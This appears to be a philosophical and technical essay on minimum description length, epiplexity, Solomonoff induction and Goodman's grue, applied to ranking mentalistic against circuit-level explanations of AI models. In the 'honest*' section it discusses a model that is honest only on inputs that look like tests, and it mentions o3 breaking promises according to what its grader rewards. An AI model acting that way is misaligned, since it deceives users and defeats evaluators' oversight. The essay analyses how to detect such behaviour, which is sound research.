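Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues build the limit on computation into the quantity itself. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* they define epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Fix a universal machine and a time limit T, and consider the programs P that can assign probabilities to the possible data X within that limit. Among these, P* is the program that minimizes

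|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X).

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to write down the data using the program's probabilities. Epiplexity is |P*|, the length of the best program. Time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits still needed to write down the data using P*, which is the part that looks random to this observer.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long output that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce it. But for an observer limited to fast programs, it has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

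The team also trained language models to predict what cellular automata do over 48 steps. An 8-bit table defines each automaton, so their programs are about equally long. But the models soon learned everything about rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept finding structure in rule 54.

This is a reason to use high-level vocabularies even when they don't make descriptions shorter. With unlimited computation, the few rules of Conway's Game of Life, another cellular automaton, are enough to predict everything in it. An observer with less computation does better by learning which kinds of moving objects appear and how they behave, even though that takes a longer model. Mental terms may likewise be useful without giving the shortest description, because predicting with them takes less computation. McCarthy suggested this reason when he complained that full simulation was too slow.

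Epiplexity also has drawbacks. Nobody can search all the programs that fit within a time limit, so the team trains neural networks and estimates the length of the best program from how training went. Better tuning makes the estimates more accurate, so unequal effort is a problem here too. The quick method subtracts one upper bound from another, so its result isn't a bound, and it is usually several times larger than the result of a more rigorous method that takes 2 to 10 times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data, which one would need to train a network on epiplexity directly. Epiplexity is a property of a body of data and an observer, so like K it is the same for two rival accounts of the same behavior.

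### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's method of prediction starts from a prior, an assignment of probabilities to sequences before any data come in. The method depends on the choice of a machine, and it is uncomputable. Its defenders have a different answer to each problem, but in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth argues that they can't use both answers.

1. Solomonoff's prior depends on the machine. The usual answer is convergence: with enough data, the priors for any two machines almost surely come to agree, because neither rules out anything that the other allows.
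2. None of these priors is computable. The usual answer is to use a computable approximation.
3. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a computer could generate.
4. Two computable priors may rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

Anyone who uses approximations therefore loses the guarantee of convergence, and anyone who insists on convergence needs a prior that no one can compute.

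Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, using the same trick that shows the speed prior can't be computed quickly. The sequence starts with 0 and continues with whichever bit the prior gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Because the prior is computable, so is the sequence. The prior gives each bit after the first at most an even chance, so after 20 more bits the probability of the whole sequence so far is below one in a million, and it keeps falling toward zero.

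For a prior under which every bit is a fair coin toss, this recipe produces an endless sequence of 0s. Another computable prior might assign that sequence a probability of 1. After a billion 0s, the coin-toss prior still gives another 0 a probability of one half, while the other prior gives it 1. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that priors like these may even move toward maximal disagreement as the shared evidence grows.

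One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would build in an assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid. One could instead claim to hold the ideal prior and use the approximation only to report it, but Neth doubts that a physical system, such as a person or an AI, can hold an uncomputable prior. I find no gap in the premises, but they show only that convergence isn't guaranteed, not how often the approximations people would use in practice disagree.

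### Comparing two theories already in hand

Most of this difficulty disappears when the aim is to compare two given theories instead of predicting an endless sequence. We only need to calculate each theory's total under minimum description length, using the probability it assigns to the recorded behavior. We don't need to search all programs or assign a probability to every possible hypothesis. If both theories yield their predictions in a reasonable time, anyone can check the arithmetic. Neth's dilemma doesn't arise, because the comparison doesn't rely on convergence.

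Without convergence, however, a change of vocabulary can still reverse the result unless the lead exceeds the sum of the two translation constants, and that is hard to establish. Suppose theory A takes 900 bits, theory B takes 1,600, and the constants total 600. A's lead of 700 bits exceeds that total, but the invariance theorem is about the shortest version of each theory, and B might have an equivalent version of 1,400 bits that nobody has found. If A has no shorter version, the real lead is then at most 500 bits, and another machine could reverse the order. Ruling out a shorter version of B requires a lower bound on its length, which Chaitin's theorem makes hard to get.

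The constants are less of a problem. No general method can compute them either, but any working interpreter gives an upper limit on them, and overestimating them only makes the test stricter.

Both theories also have to be definite enough to give probabilities. "It is a reward-seeker" doesn't imply how often o3 will break a promise. The mentalistic account has to include a rate for each set of documents, such as 87% and 9%, and the bits needed to encode those rates add to its length.

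## Two-part codes and a worked comparison

Stating a rate such as 87% takes only a few bits and can save many more. Copying out the record of o3's promises takes 600 bits. Anyone who first states the two rates, 87% and 9%, to the nearest percent spends 7 bits on each and can then write the record in about 298 bits, which makes 312 in all. This is a two-part code. The first part states a hypothesis H and the second gives the data D with the help of H, so the total length is

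L(H) + L(D|H).

The original form of MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest total length. Neither part of the total includes the inputs, which here are the documents. Grünwald explains that one can encode the inputs the same way under every hypothesis, so their length doesn't affect the comparison.

The 298 bits come from a correspondence between codes and probabilities. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which is log₂(1/P) each time, and no other code has a shorter average length. By the Kraft inequality, any assignment of probabilities has a code in which an outcome of probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up, and any code in which no codeword is the start of another defines probabilities in the same way. If the code treats the whole record as one outcome, rounding adds less than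 one bit in total. When the promise is broken in 87% of runs, a broken promise takes 0.20 bits and a kept one 2.94, for an average of 0.56 bits per run. When it is broken in 9% of runs, the average is 0.44.

Nothing in the 312 bits is mentalistic. Including the sentence "It is a reward-seeker" adds another 168 bits and doesn't shorten this record, because the two rates already capture what the sentence would predict about it. Over many experiments, the sentence could still save enough bits to offset its length. If it predicts only which set of documents produces the higher rate in each new experiment, it saves one bit per experiment and offsets its length after 168 experiments.

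Grünwald sees only one reasonable code for the data when the hypothesis assigns probabilities. The code for the hypothesis is more problematic, because its length depends on the vocabulary. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore defines the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. For the one-line account of o3, English serves as that background theory.

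### Refined MDL

Jorma Rissanen, who introduced MDL in 1978, later found a way to avoid encoding individual hypotheses. Refined MDL encodes the data using a whole model, meaning a set of hypotheses of the same form, such as "it breaks promises at some fixed rate". Its central code is normalized maximum likelihood (NML).

1. For every record that could have occurred, find the member of the model that fits it best, and note the probability which that member gives the record.
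2. Add up these probabilities over all possible records. The logarithm of the sum is the model's complexity, COMP.
3. The length of the actual record is log₂(1/P) + COMP, where P is the probability that its own best-fitting member gives it.

With two runs there are four possible records. The best rate is 0% if the system kept both promises and 100% if it broke both, and in each case it gives the record a probability of 1. For each of the two mixed records, the best rate is 50%, which gives a probability of 1/4. The four probabilities sum to 2.5, so COMP is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. Every record therefore takes 1.32 bits more than it would with the best rate known beforehand, and no other code has a smaller excess in the worst case.

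The result of this procedure does not depend on how one writes the parameters. Someone who states rates as odds (9% is about 1 to 10) gets the same 1.32 bits, because NML uses only the probabilities that the members of the model assign to records. In a two-part code, by contrast, the number of bits needed to state 87% can change if the allowed values are evenly spaced in odds rather than in percentages.

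NML also captures differences in flexibility that a parameter count does not. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two accounts of how people choose between lotteries. In one, people value extra money less the more they have; in the other, they value money evenly but distort probabilities. Both accounts have two adjustable parameters, but the first has a complexity of about 2.7 bits and the second about 7.4, because the second's parameters can produce a wider range of choices. When Cueva generated data from the first account, two standard criteria that count parameters identified it in only 48% of 10,000 simulated datasets, while MDL identified it in 99%.

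Some mentalistic accounts give no probabilities and only say which outcomes to expect. Cueva scores these too, adding bits for the number of outcomes a theory allows as well as for its misses. Suppose there are 16 possible outcomes, which a plain list records in 4 bits each. A theory that allows four of them and is right three quarters of the time needs about 3.2 bits per outcome. If it had to allow eight to be right that often, it would need about 4.1 bits, more than the plain list. An account that fits most of what a model does only because it allows almost any outcome can therefore be worse than no account.

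For yes-or-no outputs, the sum in step 2 is always finite. For quantities without an upper limit it can be infinite, so *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) weights the parameters with a luckiness function. In the two-run example, one could multiply each probability by 1 minus the rate of broken promises before looking for the best fit. Two kept promises would then take 0.53 bits and two broken ones 3.29, instead of 1.32 each. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) points out that the resulting complexity depends on which luckiness function the user chooses.

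Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, distinguish such a weight from a belief. The weight determines which data one will be lucky with, getting good results from a small sample, and one can choose it for purely practical reasons. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* suggests using such a weight to favor human-readable explanations of networks without asserting that networks are understandable. Someone could similarly give mental terms short codes in the hope that they will work, without believing that AI systems have beliefs.

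Refined MDL still leaves the choice of model open. Suppose the chance that a system breaks a promise depends on what it did in the previous run. We can simplify this model by ignoring the previous run or by assuming that the system repeats its last choice equally often whether it kept or broke the promise. Each simplification leaves one parameter. Grünwald, who gives the abstract version of this example, concedes that MDL has no precise rule for choosing between the two simplifications and that the choice can change the result on small samples.

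The problem is worse for explanations of AI systems, because an explanation with nothing left to adjust is a model with only one member. Its probabilities add up to 1, so its COMP is zero, whether it takes 200 bits to state or 50,000. Length matters again only if we consider the set of alternatives from which the explanation was chosen. A set of N explanations has a COMP of at most log₂ N, so the set of all circuit-level accounts of up to 50,000 bits can have a COMP of about 50,000 bits. But which accounts fit within 50,000 bits depends on the vocabulary. The vocabulary can therefore still determine the set, even though refined MDL gives the same result however the parameters of a given set are written.

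### An invented comparison

The two-part code shows most clearly how vocabulary and data interact. All the numbers in this example are invented. A system answers yes or no to n inputs. A mentalistic account predicts the answers with 10% errors, and a circuit-level account with 2%. At 10%, a correct prediction costs 0.152 bits and an error 3.32, an average of 0.469 bits per output. At 2% the average is 0.141. (Stating the error rates adds roughly ½ log₂ n bits to each account, which cancels.)

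If mental terms are primitive, the mentalistic account takes 200 bits to state and the circuit-level account takes 50,000, including 30,000 to define circuit terms. If circuit terms are primitive, the circuit-level account takes 20,000 bits and the mentalistic account takes 100,200, including 100,000 to define mental terms.

| Outputs | Mentalistic, mental terms primitive | Circuit-level, mental terms primitive | Mentalistic, circuit terms primitive | Circuit-level, circuit terms primitive |
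|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50,000 | 100,200 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,890 | 51,414 | 104,890 | 21,414 |
| 152,000 | 71,487 | 71,499 | 171,487 | 41,499 |
| 1,000,000 | 469,196 | 191,441 | 569,196 | 161,441 |

If mental terms are primitive, the mentalistic account is 49,800 bits shorter before any outputs are encoded. It needs about 0.328 bits more than the circuit-level account to encode each output, so the circuit-level account becomes shorter overall after about 152,000 outputs. If circuit terms are primitive, the circuit-level account is shorter from the start. Changing the vocabulary shifts the difference in length by 130,000 bits, the combined length of the two sets of definitions.

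Up to 152,000 outputs, which account has the shorter total description depends on the vocabulary. Beyond that, the circuit-level account has the shorter total in both vocabularies, mainly because it makes fewer errors, not because it is simpler. At a million outputs, it makes 20,000 errors and its rival makes 100,000, but with mental terms primitive, it takes 250 times as long to state.

At 10,000 outputs, with mental terms primitive, MDL ranks the mentalistic account ahead of the circuit-level account by more than 46,000 bits, even though the mentalistic account has made 1,000 errors and the circuit-level account only 200. Whether this ranking is sensible depends on whether researchers built the circuit-level account from these same outputs. If they did, its low error rate proves little, because 50,000 bits would have been enough to memorize all 10,000 answers. If they finished it before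 seeing any of the outputs, 200 errors against 1,000 is overwhelming evidence that it predicts better. Grünwald and Roos show that any method of predicting outputs one at a time defines a code for the whole record. On that reading, the code length for an account fixed in advance includes only the bits needed to correct its errors.

When circuit terms are primitive, the circuit-level account becomes shorter than a plain list of the outputs only after about 23,300 outputs, and the mentalistic account only after about 188,700. At 10,000 outputs, the circuit-level account is far shorter than the mentalistic one but still more than twice as long as the list.

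The figures of 0.469 and 0.141 bits hold only if errors are equally likely on every input and have no pattern. The philosopher James McAllister has questioned whether one can dismiss what a pattern leaves unexplained as noise. If the errors don't meet these conditions, more data may not help. Grünwald and John Langford found classification problems in which a version of MDL that makes no assumptions about the noise keeps choosing overly complex hypotheses no matter how much data it gets.

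### When the accounts fit equally well

Suppose instead that the circuit-level account also errs on 10% of outputs. Both totals then grow by 0.469 bits per output, so the gap between them stays constant. The mentalistic account is 49,800 bits shorter if mental terms are primitive and 80,200 bits longer if circuit terms are primitive. After a billion outputs, 49,800 bits is only about 0.01% of the total, but MDL ranks accounts by which total is smaller, so the choice of vocabulary determines the ranking for every n.

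When the difference in fit is small, it takes many outputs to break the tie. If mental terms are primitive and the circuit-level account errs on 9.9% of outputs, it overtakes the mentalistic account only after nearly 16 million outputs.

Equal fit is not rare. A mentalistic account and a circuit-level account can both predict a system's outputs perfectly, as with the chess program that plays as if it had a table of perfect play. People who argue that both kinds of explanation can be true of the same system should expect such cases, where which total is shorter depends only on the vocabulary.

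A tolerance for errors has a similar effect. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes choosing the least complex explanation among those that are faithful enough, instead of minimizing the sum. The two accounts in the original example have errors of 10% and 2%, so a tolerance of 5% admits only the circuit-level account, and length doesn't affect the choice. A tolerance of 15% admits both, and the choice again depends on the vocabulary for every n.

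### Vocabularies with no translation constant

The 130,000 bits stay fixed because each vocabulary can define the other's terms once and then reuse the definitions. The invariance theorem guarantees this for universal machines. Weaker vocabularies, such as a table of states or a list of rules, may be unable to express an interpreter, and then the difference in length between two descriptions can grow without limit.

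A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. For example, a nondeterministic automaton, which can guess, needs 21 states to check the rule "the 20th symbol from the end is a 1". It guesses that some 1 is the 20th symbol from the end and counts the 19 that should follow. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it has to track the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Moving the critical symbol one place further from the end adds one state to the first machine and doubles the number of states in the second.

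The gap in description length between some vocabularies is worse than exponential. *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* (Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith, 2023) reports a result by Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer about context-free grammars, which are rules for building strings out of parts. Even when a finite automaton can recognize exactly the strings that a grammar generates, no computable function of the grammar's length limits how large the automaton may have to be.

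Similar gaps affect transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study an idealized transformer in which each attention step looks up exactly one position in the text. They show that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially in N can check a count that runs up to 2^(2^N). The shortest string it accepts is then extremely long. Any automaton that accepts at least one string accepts one shorter than its number of states, so an equivalent automaton needs more states than that string has symbols. An equivalent recurrent network (an older design that reads text in order) or formula of temporal logic (which expresses statements such as "an a comes before every b") sometimes has to be exponentially larger than the transformer.

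These proofs show that such transformers exist, but they don't show how often training produces one. They also show that a state table or a list of temporal rules describing a network might be impractically long even if the network is small. A description in mental terms has the same weakness if it can only list beliefs and goals and can't define new terms. It might then need a separate belief for every case of a behavior that a short program generates.

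Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that checking whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so the check is infeasible in the worst case. Two accounts may therefore fit every input equally well without anyone being able to confirm it.

### Encoding activations as well as outputs

The comparison also depends on what goes into the data and, even when that is only outputs, on which inputs produced them. Cueva found that when the lotteries in an experiment offer similar payoffs, accounts based on the value of money become less complex, because changing their parameters hardly changes the predictions. Accounts of what a model wants could similarly look simpler than they are if the grader rewards the same thing in every test prompt.

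A larger change is to require each account to reproduce the activations too, in line with what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness.

The comparison changes if each output in the original example comes with a record of 100 yes-or-no facts about the activations, such as whether a particular feature is active. (These numbers are invented too.) Each fact is true half the time. The mentalistic account has no implications for these facts, so encoding them takes all 100 bits. The circuit-level account predicts each fact with a 10% error rate, so encoding them takes 46.9 bits. Including the output, the total per case is about 100.5 bits under the mentalistic account and about 47.0 under the circuit-level account. With mental terms primitive, the circuit-level account now gives the shorter total description after about 930 cases instead of 152,000.

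The new data also distinguish between accounts that predict outputs equally well. If both accounts err on 10% of outputs, the circuit-level account gives the shorter total description after about 940 cases, although it would not do so with any number of outputs alone.

Researchers who only want to predict what a model will do on familiar inputs have no reason to penalize an explanation for ignoring activations. The penalty is easier to justify if they worry that the model might behave differently on new inputs, because two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test and different outputs on other inputs. But the choice of which facts to record can still favor one explanation. Recording the features that researchers used to build their circuit-level account gives that account an advantage. The mentalistic account might predict better if they record the model's answers to questions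 about its goals.

A mentalistic account can also cover activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the descriptions consist of four or five short fragments, and that the rebuilt activations capture about 60% to 80% of the variation at one layer of three Claude models.

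If the errors followed a bell curve and were equally large in every direction, capturing 60% to 80% of the variation would save roughly 0.66 to 1.16 bits per number. For an activation of 4,000 numbers (a round figure for illustration), that is about 2,600 to 4,600 bits. A 300-character English description takes 2,400 bits, so the net saving would be about 200 to 2,200 bits per activation, not counting the second network. That network is a copy of roughly the first two thirds of the model. For a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, the copy takes up about a trillion bits, and offsetting them would require more than 400 million activations even at the higher saving.

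Šekrst and Geld object that rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that the description is true. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and pushed the model's activations along the difference between the two. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another test, they changed a description to say that even numbers were penalized rather than rewarded, and the model's outputs changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of an underlying belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a mere disposition toward certain outputs, would respond to the push in the same way.

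Description length doesn't settle this dispute, because it rewards any text from which the second network can rebuild the activation. The training objective itself doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Initial training on readable summaries and a penalty for drifting from that style keep the text in fluent English. Suppose one pair of networks produced "It is thinking about the grader" for an activation and another pair consistently produced "It is hungry" for the same one. If both pairs rebuilt the activation equally well, the second description would rank higher because it is 19 characters shorter.

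## Grue and gerrymandered predicates

If explanations were ranked by their length in English, "It is hungry" would outrank "It is thinking about the grader" only because English has a short word for hunger. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used invented color words to show that the choice of vocabulary can make an absurd prediction look like the simplest one.

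A thing is grue if it is examined before 2030 and is green, or is not examined before 2030 and is blue. It is bleen if it is examined before 2030 and is blue, or is not examined before 2030 and is green. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds seem to be as good evidence that all emeralds are grue as that all emeralds are green. But the grue hypothesis implies that any emerald not examined before 2030 is blue. Goodman used the term "projectible" for predicates like "green", which we can extend from past cases to new ones, and asked what makes "grue" different.

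Definitions of "grue" vary. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers emeralds that are green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterward, so each emerald would have to change color on that date. Under Goodman's definition, which *Clear Thinking, vague thinking and paradoxes* (2017) also uses, no emerald has to change color. If all emeralds are grue in this sense, those examined before the cutoff date are green and the rest have always been blue. Pointing out that emeralds keep their color therefore doesn't refute this version of the hypothesis.

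The date is arbitrary. Hutter (2009) set it at 2020 in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, and green emeralds found since then refute that version. But those same emeralds are grue if the date is 2030, so refuting one version does not refute versions with later dates.

### Green in a language without "green"

Whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which color words are basic. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words would need a date to define "green". For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is bleen. This definition has the same form as ours for "grue", so a rule that excludes "grue" because its definition mentions a date would exclude "green" from their language.

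In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) recounts that Goodman considered whether "grue" is defective because it refers to a particular time or because it is defined using other predicates. Neither explanation works, because "green" has both features in a language that takes "grue" as basic.

Syntax alone does not distinguish good predicates from bad ones. People recognize green at a glance and need a calendar to recognize grue, but that difference comes from human eyesight, not from the form of the definitions.

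Description lengths show the same symmetry. Suppose each language has 1,024 basic words, each with a 10-bit code. In the language with a word for green but not for grue, "All emeralds are green" needs three codes (all, emeralds, green), or 30 bits, and the rival hypothesis needs seven (all, emeralds, if, examined before, 2030, green, blue), or 70 bits. In the language with a word for grue but not for green, the lengths are reversed.

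| | "Green" and "blue" basic | "Grue" and "bleen" basic |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 30 bits | 70 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 70 bits | 30 bits |

If we weight a hypothesis of n bits by 2^−n, the 40-bit gap makes the green hypothesis about a trillion times as probable as its rival in our language, and a trillionth as probable in theirs. Emeralds examined before 2030 don't change this gap, because both hypotheses fit them equally well, but emeralds first examined later would change it quickly. If each hypothesis allows for 1% exceptions, an emerald of the expected color takes about 0.01 bits to encode and one of the wrong color takes 6.64. Seven green emeralds first examined in 2030 or later would therefore overcome a 40-bit lead for grue.

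### Defining a word once

Aaronson is not very troubled by grue. If we choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect the world to be cumbersome to describe. Aaronson compares this to a programming language that has no multiplication but does have the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would define multiplication by means of F and then forget about F. One definition that works is

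xy = (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y) / 2.

For 3 times 4, F(3, 4) is 62 and F(3, 0) is 42, so the formula gives (62 − 42 + 4) / 2 = 12. Once the programmer has defined "times" with this formula, they can write it as easily as anyone else.

Aaronson roughly guesses that descriptions might be ten times as long for someone who has to spell out "green" in terms of grue and bleen every time. But in any language that allows definitions, one can define "green" once and reuse it, which adds a fixed number of bits. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated. Here n is the number of bits needed to specify a single case, not the number of emeralds, and Aaronson grants that vocabulary could still matter for predicting the emeralds' future color.

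Whether the bits added by a one-time definition matter depends on how close the competing explanation is in length. In the 10-bit code, defining "green" takes seven codes, or 70 bits, and spelling the word out takes 40 extra bits each time, so the definition saves bits overall once the word is used twice. In a 10,000-word book on gemstones that mentions green 200 times, spelling it out would add 8,000 bits to a total of 100,000. Defining it once adds 70, or 0.07%. If a competing book is 5,000 bits longer for other reasons, those 70 bits can't change the ranking.

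But if the competing book differs only in having "grue" wherever the original has "green", the original is 70 bits shorter in our language and 70 bits longer in the other. Those 70 bits are still a tiny share of the total, but they decide the ranking, and no evidence before 2030 can outweigh them. Every grue-like rival is like this, because it is a successful theory with one term changed.

The 100,000 bits that define mental terms in the invented comparison of two accounts can also be divided among many uses. If the same definitions serve in accounts of 10,000 behaviors, they add 10 bits to each. A term coined for a single behavior is worth defining only if it shortens the rest of that one account by more than the length of its whole definition.

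Aaronson concedes that it still has to be explained why green and multiplication fit the structure of the world while grue and F do not. Aaronson considers this a question about the world, which no purely linguistic analysis can answer.

### Does universal induction solve the puzzle?

Rathmanner and Hutter claim that universal induction, Solomonoff's method of prediction, solves the problem of inductive inference. Their list of the puzzles it settles omits grue, but Hutter lists grue among the problems that an earlier paper argues the theory overcomes. He adds that the arguments probably won't convince the scientific world yet and need more work.

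We can test the claim on two people who record the colors of newly found emeralds. Ann writes 1 for green and 0 for blue, while Ben writes 1 for grue and 0 for bleen. At the end of 2029, each has the same string of a million 1s. They give it to the same universal predictor, running on the same machine, and the predictor assigns a high probability to another 1. Ann therefore expects the next emerald to be green, and Ben expects it to be blue.

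Choosing a small, natural machine doesn't help, because Ann and Ben already share one. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that translating programs into assembly language, a processor's basic instructions, exposes any long string hidden behind a short name. That works against a machine rigged to print one string, but Ben's string contains nothing hidden, because the date comes in only when he interprets the 1s. Adding background knowledge, which Rathmanner and Hutter suggest when the data is short, doesn't help either if that knowledge consists of earlier color observations, since those look the same in both notations.

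Müller's *Law without law* (2017) has the same difficulty in a theory based on algorithmic probability. One of its theorems implies that if a computable yes-or-no test has returned "yes" for long enough, it will very probably continue to do so. The theorem covers both a test of whether the last bit of a record is 1 and a test that gives the same answer until the record is N bits long and the opposite answer from then on. Müller resolves the conflict by noting that the theorem applies only once the record is long enough, which gives no guidance to an observer whose record is still shorter than N bits.

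Universal induction guarantees that Ben will recover. If emeralds turn out to be green, Ben's record will be a million 1s followed by 0s. Suppose the shortest program for that sequence takes 50 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound that implies the probabilities Ben's predictor assigns to wrong answers add up to at most 50 × ln 2, or about 35, over the entire sequence. This is a strong long-run result, but it doesn't settle whether to believe Ann or Ben at the end of 2029.

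Even with Ann's notation, the method gives a change of color some probability. After n green emeralds in a row, the probability that the next is blue is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. Since round numbers have short descriptions, a blue emerald is more probable after 1,000,000 green ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this caution is reasonable because the world is full of structure and simple numbers are more likely to be significant.

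Sterkenburg points out that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. This includes a method that predicts green emeralds until 2030 and blue ones afterward. Hutter calls identifying natural machines the field's most important open problem and probably its hardest. Solving the grue problem would also require a natural way of recording observations.

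Some philosophers accept "grue" as a predicate and instead reject the principle that each instance of a generalization supports it. Leike and Hutter (2015) also reject the principle, but for a different reason. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* proves that under universal induction, seeing a black raven sometimes lowers the probability that all ravens are black. Rejecting the principle still doesn't tell us what color to expect in 2030.

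### A model that is honest*

Scorzato (2025) warns in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that solving the grue case alone is not enough, because Goodman chose grue as the smallest example of a general problem about scientific theories. For instance, banning predicates that refer to dates would not exclude gerrymandered predicates that divide cases in some other way.

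A model is honest* if it is honest on inputs that look like tests and deceptive on all others, and deceptive* if it is deceptive on inputs that look like tests and honest on all others. An honest model is then honest* on inputs that look like tests and deceptive* on the rest, so each pair of predicates can be defined in terms of the other, as with the color predicates.

Let "honest*" mean honest when an input looks like a test and deceptive otherwise. Suppose researchers put 10,000 test questions to a model and get an honest answer every time. "It is honest" and "It is honest*" fit these answers equally well. If "honest*" is a basic term, the second account is shorter, but if the model is in fact honest everywhere, that account wrongly predicts that it will deceive its ordinary users. In English, "It is honest" is shorter, but it is badly wrong if the model is honest only when an input looks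 like a test.

I think the risk of relying on English vocabulary deserves more weight for AI than for emeralds. Emeralds don't change color with the date, but a model responds to its inputs, and training can make its behavior depend on almost any feature of them. Someone who tested o3 only after training it on the documents in which the grader prefers honesty would have seen a model that usually keeps its promises. Whether it usually keeps them depends on which of the two sets of documents it was trained on, but "does what it believes its grader rewards" describes it in both cases. A predicate that looks gerrymandered in one vocabulary can therefore be uniform in another.

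To tell honest from honest*, researchers need inputs that don't look like tests but have answers they can check. Suppose "It is honest*" takes 60 more bits to state than "It is honest", and both explanations allow for 5% exceptions. Each deceptive answer to such an input then favors honest* by about 4.25 bits, so 15 of them would outweigh the 60-bit difference. In a vocabulary where "It is honest" takes 60 more bits, 15 honest answers would outweigh the difference.

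The hard part is finding the inputs, because a question that looks staged can't distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only when tested, just as an emerald examined in 2029 can't distinguish green from grue. Researchers could check a sample of answers from real use, or take real requests and change only the part that a model might react to. Each test rules out only the dividing lines that its inputs cross. If every input is in English, the test can't rule out a model that is honest in English and deceptive in French.

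More questions of the original kind don't help. Aaronson describes the general problem in PAC-learning, a standard mathematical theory of learning from examples. The theory's guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same distribution as the examples, which he considers its most serious drawback.

### One name for forty unrelated components

Researchers can misuse names in the same way in circuit-level accounts. Suppose they describe a network using 10 million features, pick 40 unrelated ones, and call them "the quorum". They then explain the model's broken promises by saying "It breaks its promise when most of the quorum is active." If "quorum" is a basic term, this explanation takes about 100 bits at 10 bits a word.

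Picking 40 features out of 10 million takes about 770 bits, so there are about 2^770 possible quorums. If each had an even chance of agreeing with each result in a record of 600 runs, roughly 2^170 of them would agree with the entire record by chance. Nobody could search them all, but even a partial search can find a quorum that fits the record much better than it would fit new runs. The researchers would then seem to have replaced a 600-bit record with a 100-bit theory.

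Including the definition of "quorum" brings the account to about 870 bits, which is longer than the record it explains. Counting the definition is enough to identify the bad predicate here, without any new data, because the definition is long compared with the data. This check doesn't catch "grue", whose definition needs only one date. With a record of 100,000 runs, the 770 bits would be a small addition, but a quorum that matched all of those runs would be very unlikely to do so by luck.

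Researchers can test the quorum further on new runs. If it fit the earlier runs by luck, it should agree with the model's behavior in about 50 of 100 new runs, and the chance that it agrees in 70 or more is less than 1 in 10,000. Researchers can also suppress the quorum and check whether the model's behavior changes more than it does when they suppress 40 other features chosen at random.

A name can also cover components that all matter but have separate functions. Suppose some of the 40 features detect promises, others detect French, and the rest help with rhymes. "The quorum handles promises, French and rhymes" is short and true, but we would learn nothing about one half of the features by studying the other. To test for this, researchers can study 20 of them, predict how the other 20 will respond to new inputs, and check the predictions. If the predictions succeed, the features belong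 together even if they are scattered across the network.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, such as a photo of a dog that looks unchanged to people but that a network labels a cat. Ilyas and colleagues, whom Buckner cites, found evidence against the view, once held by many researchers, that networks make these mistakes because they have picked up random quirks of their training data. They altered photos so that a network misclassified them, gave each photo the wrong label that the alteration was meant to produce, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the training set was full of dogs labeled as cats. The new network still classified ordinary photos much better than chance, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs.

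English has no words for these patterns. Describing one would take a long list of relationships between pixels and would look as gerrymandered as grue, although the network may represent the pattern as a single feature.

Researchers call such features "non-robust", which Buckner glosses as incomprehensible to humans. Ilyas and colleagues also use the term to mean that a small change to the image can reverse what the feature indicates. This fragility is a fault in the feature itself, at least for some purposes, whereas the incomprehensibility comes from the limits of human vocabulary and perception. The features predict well on new, ordinary photos and badly on photos that someone has tampered with, so they are good enough for sorting holiday pictures but not for a security camera that someone may want to fool.

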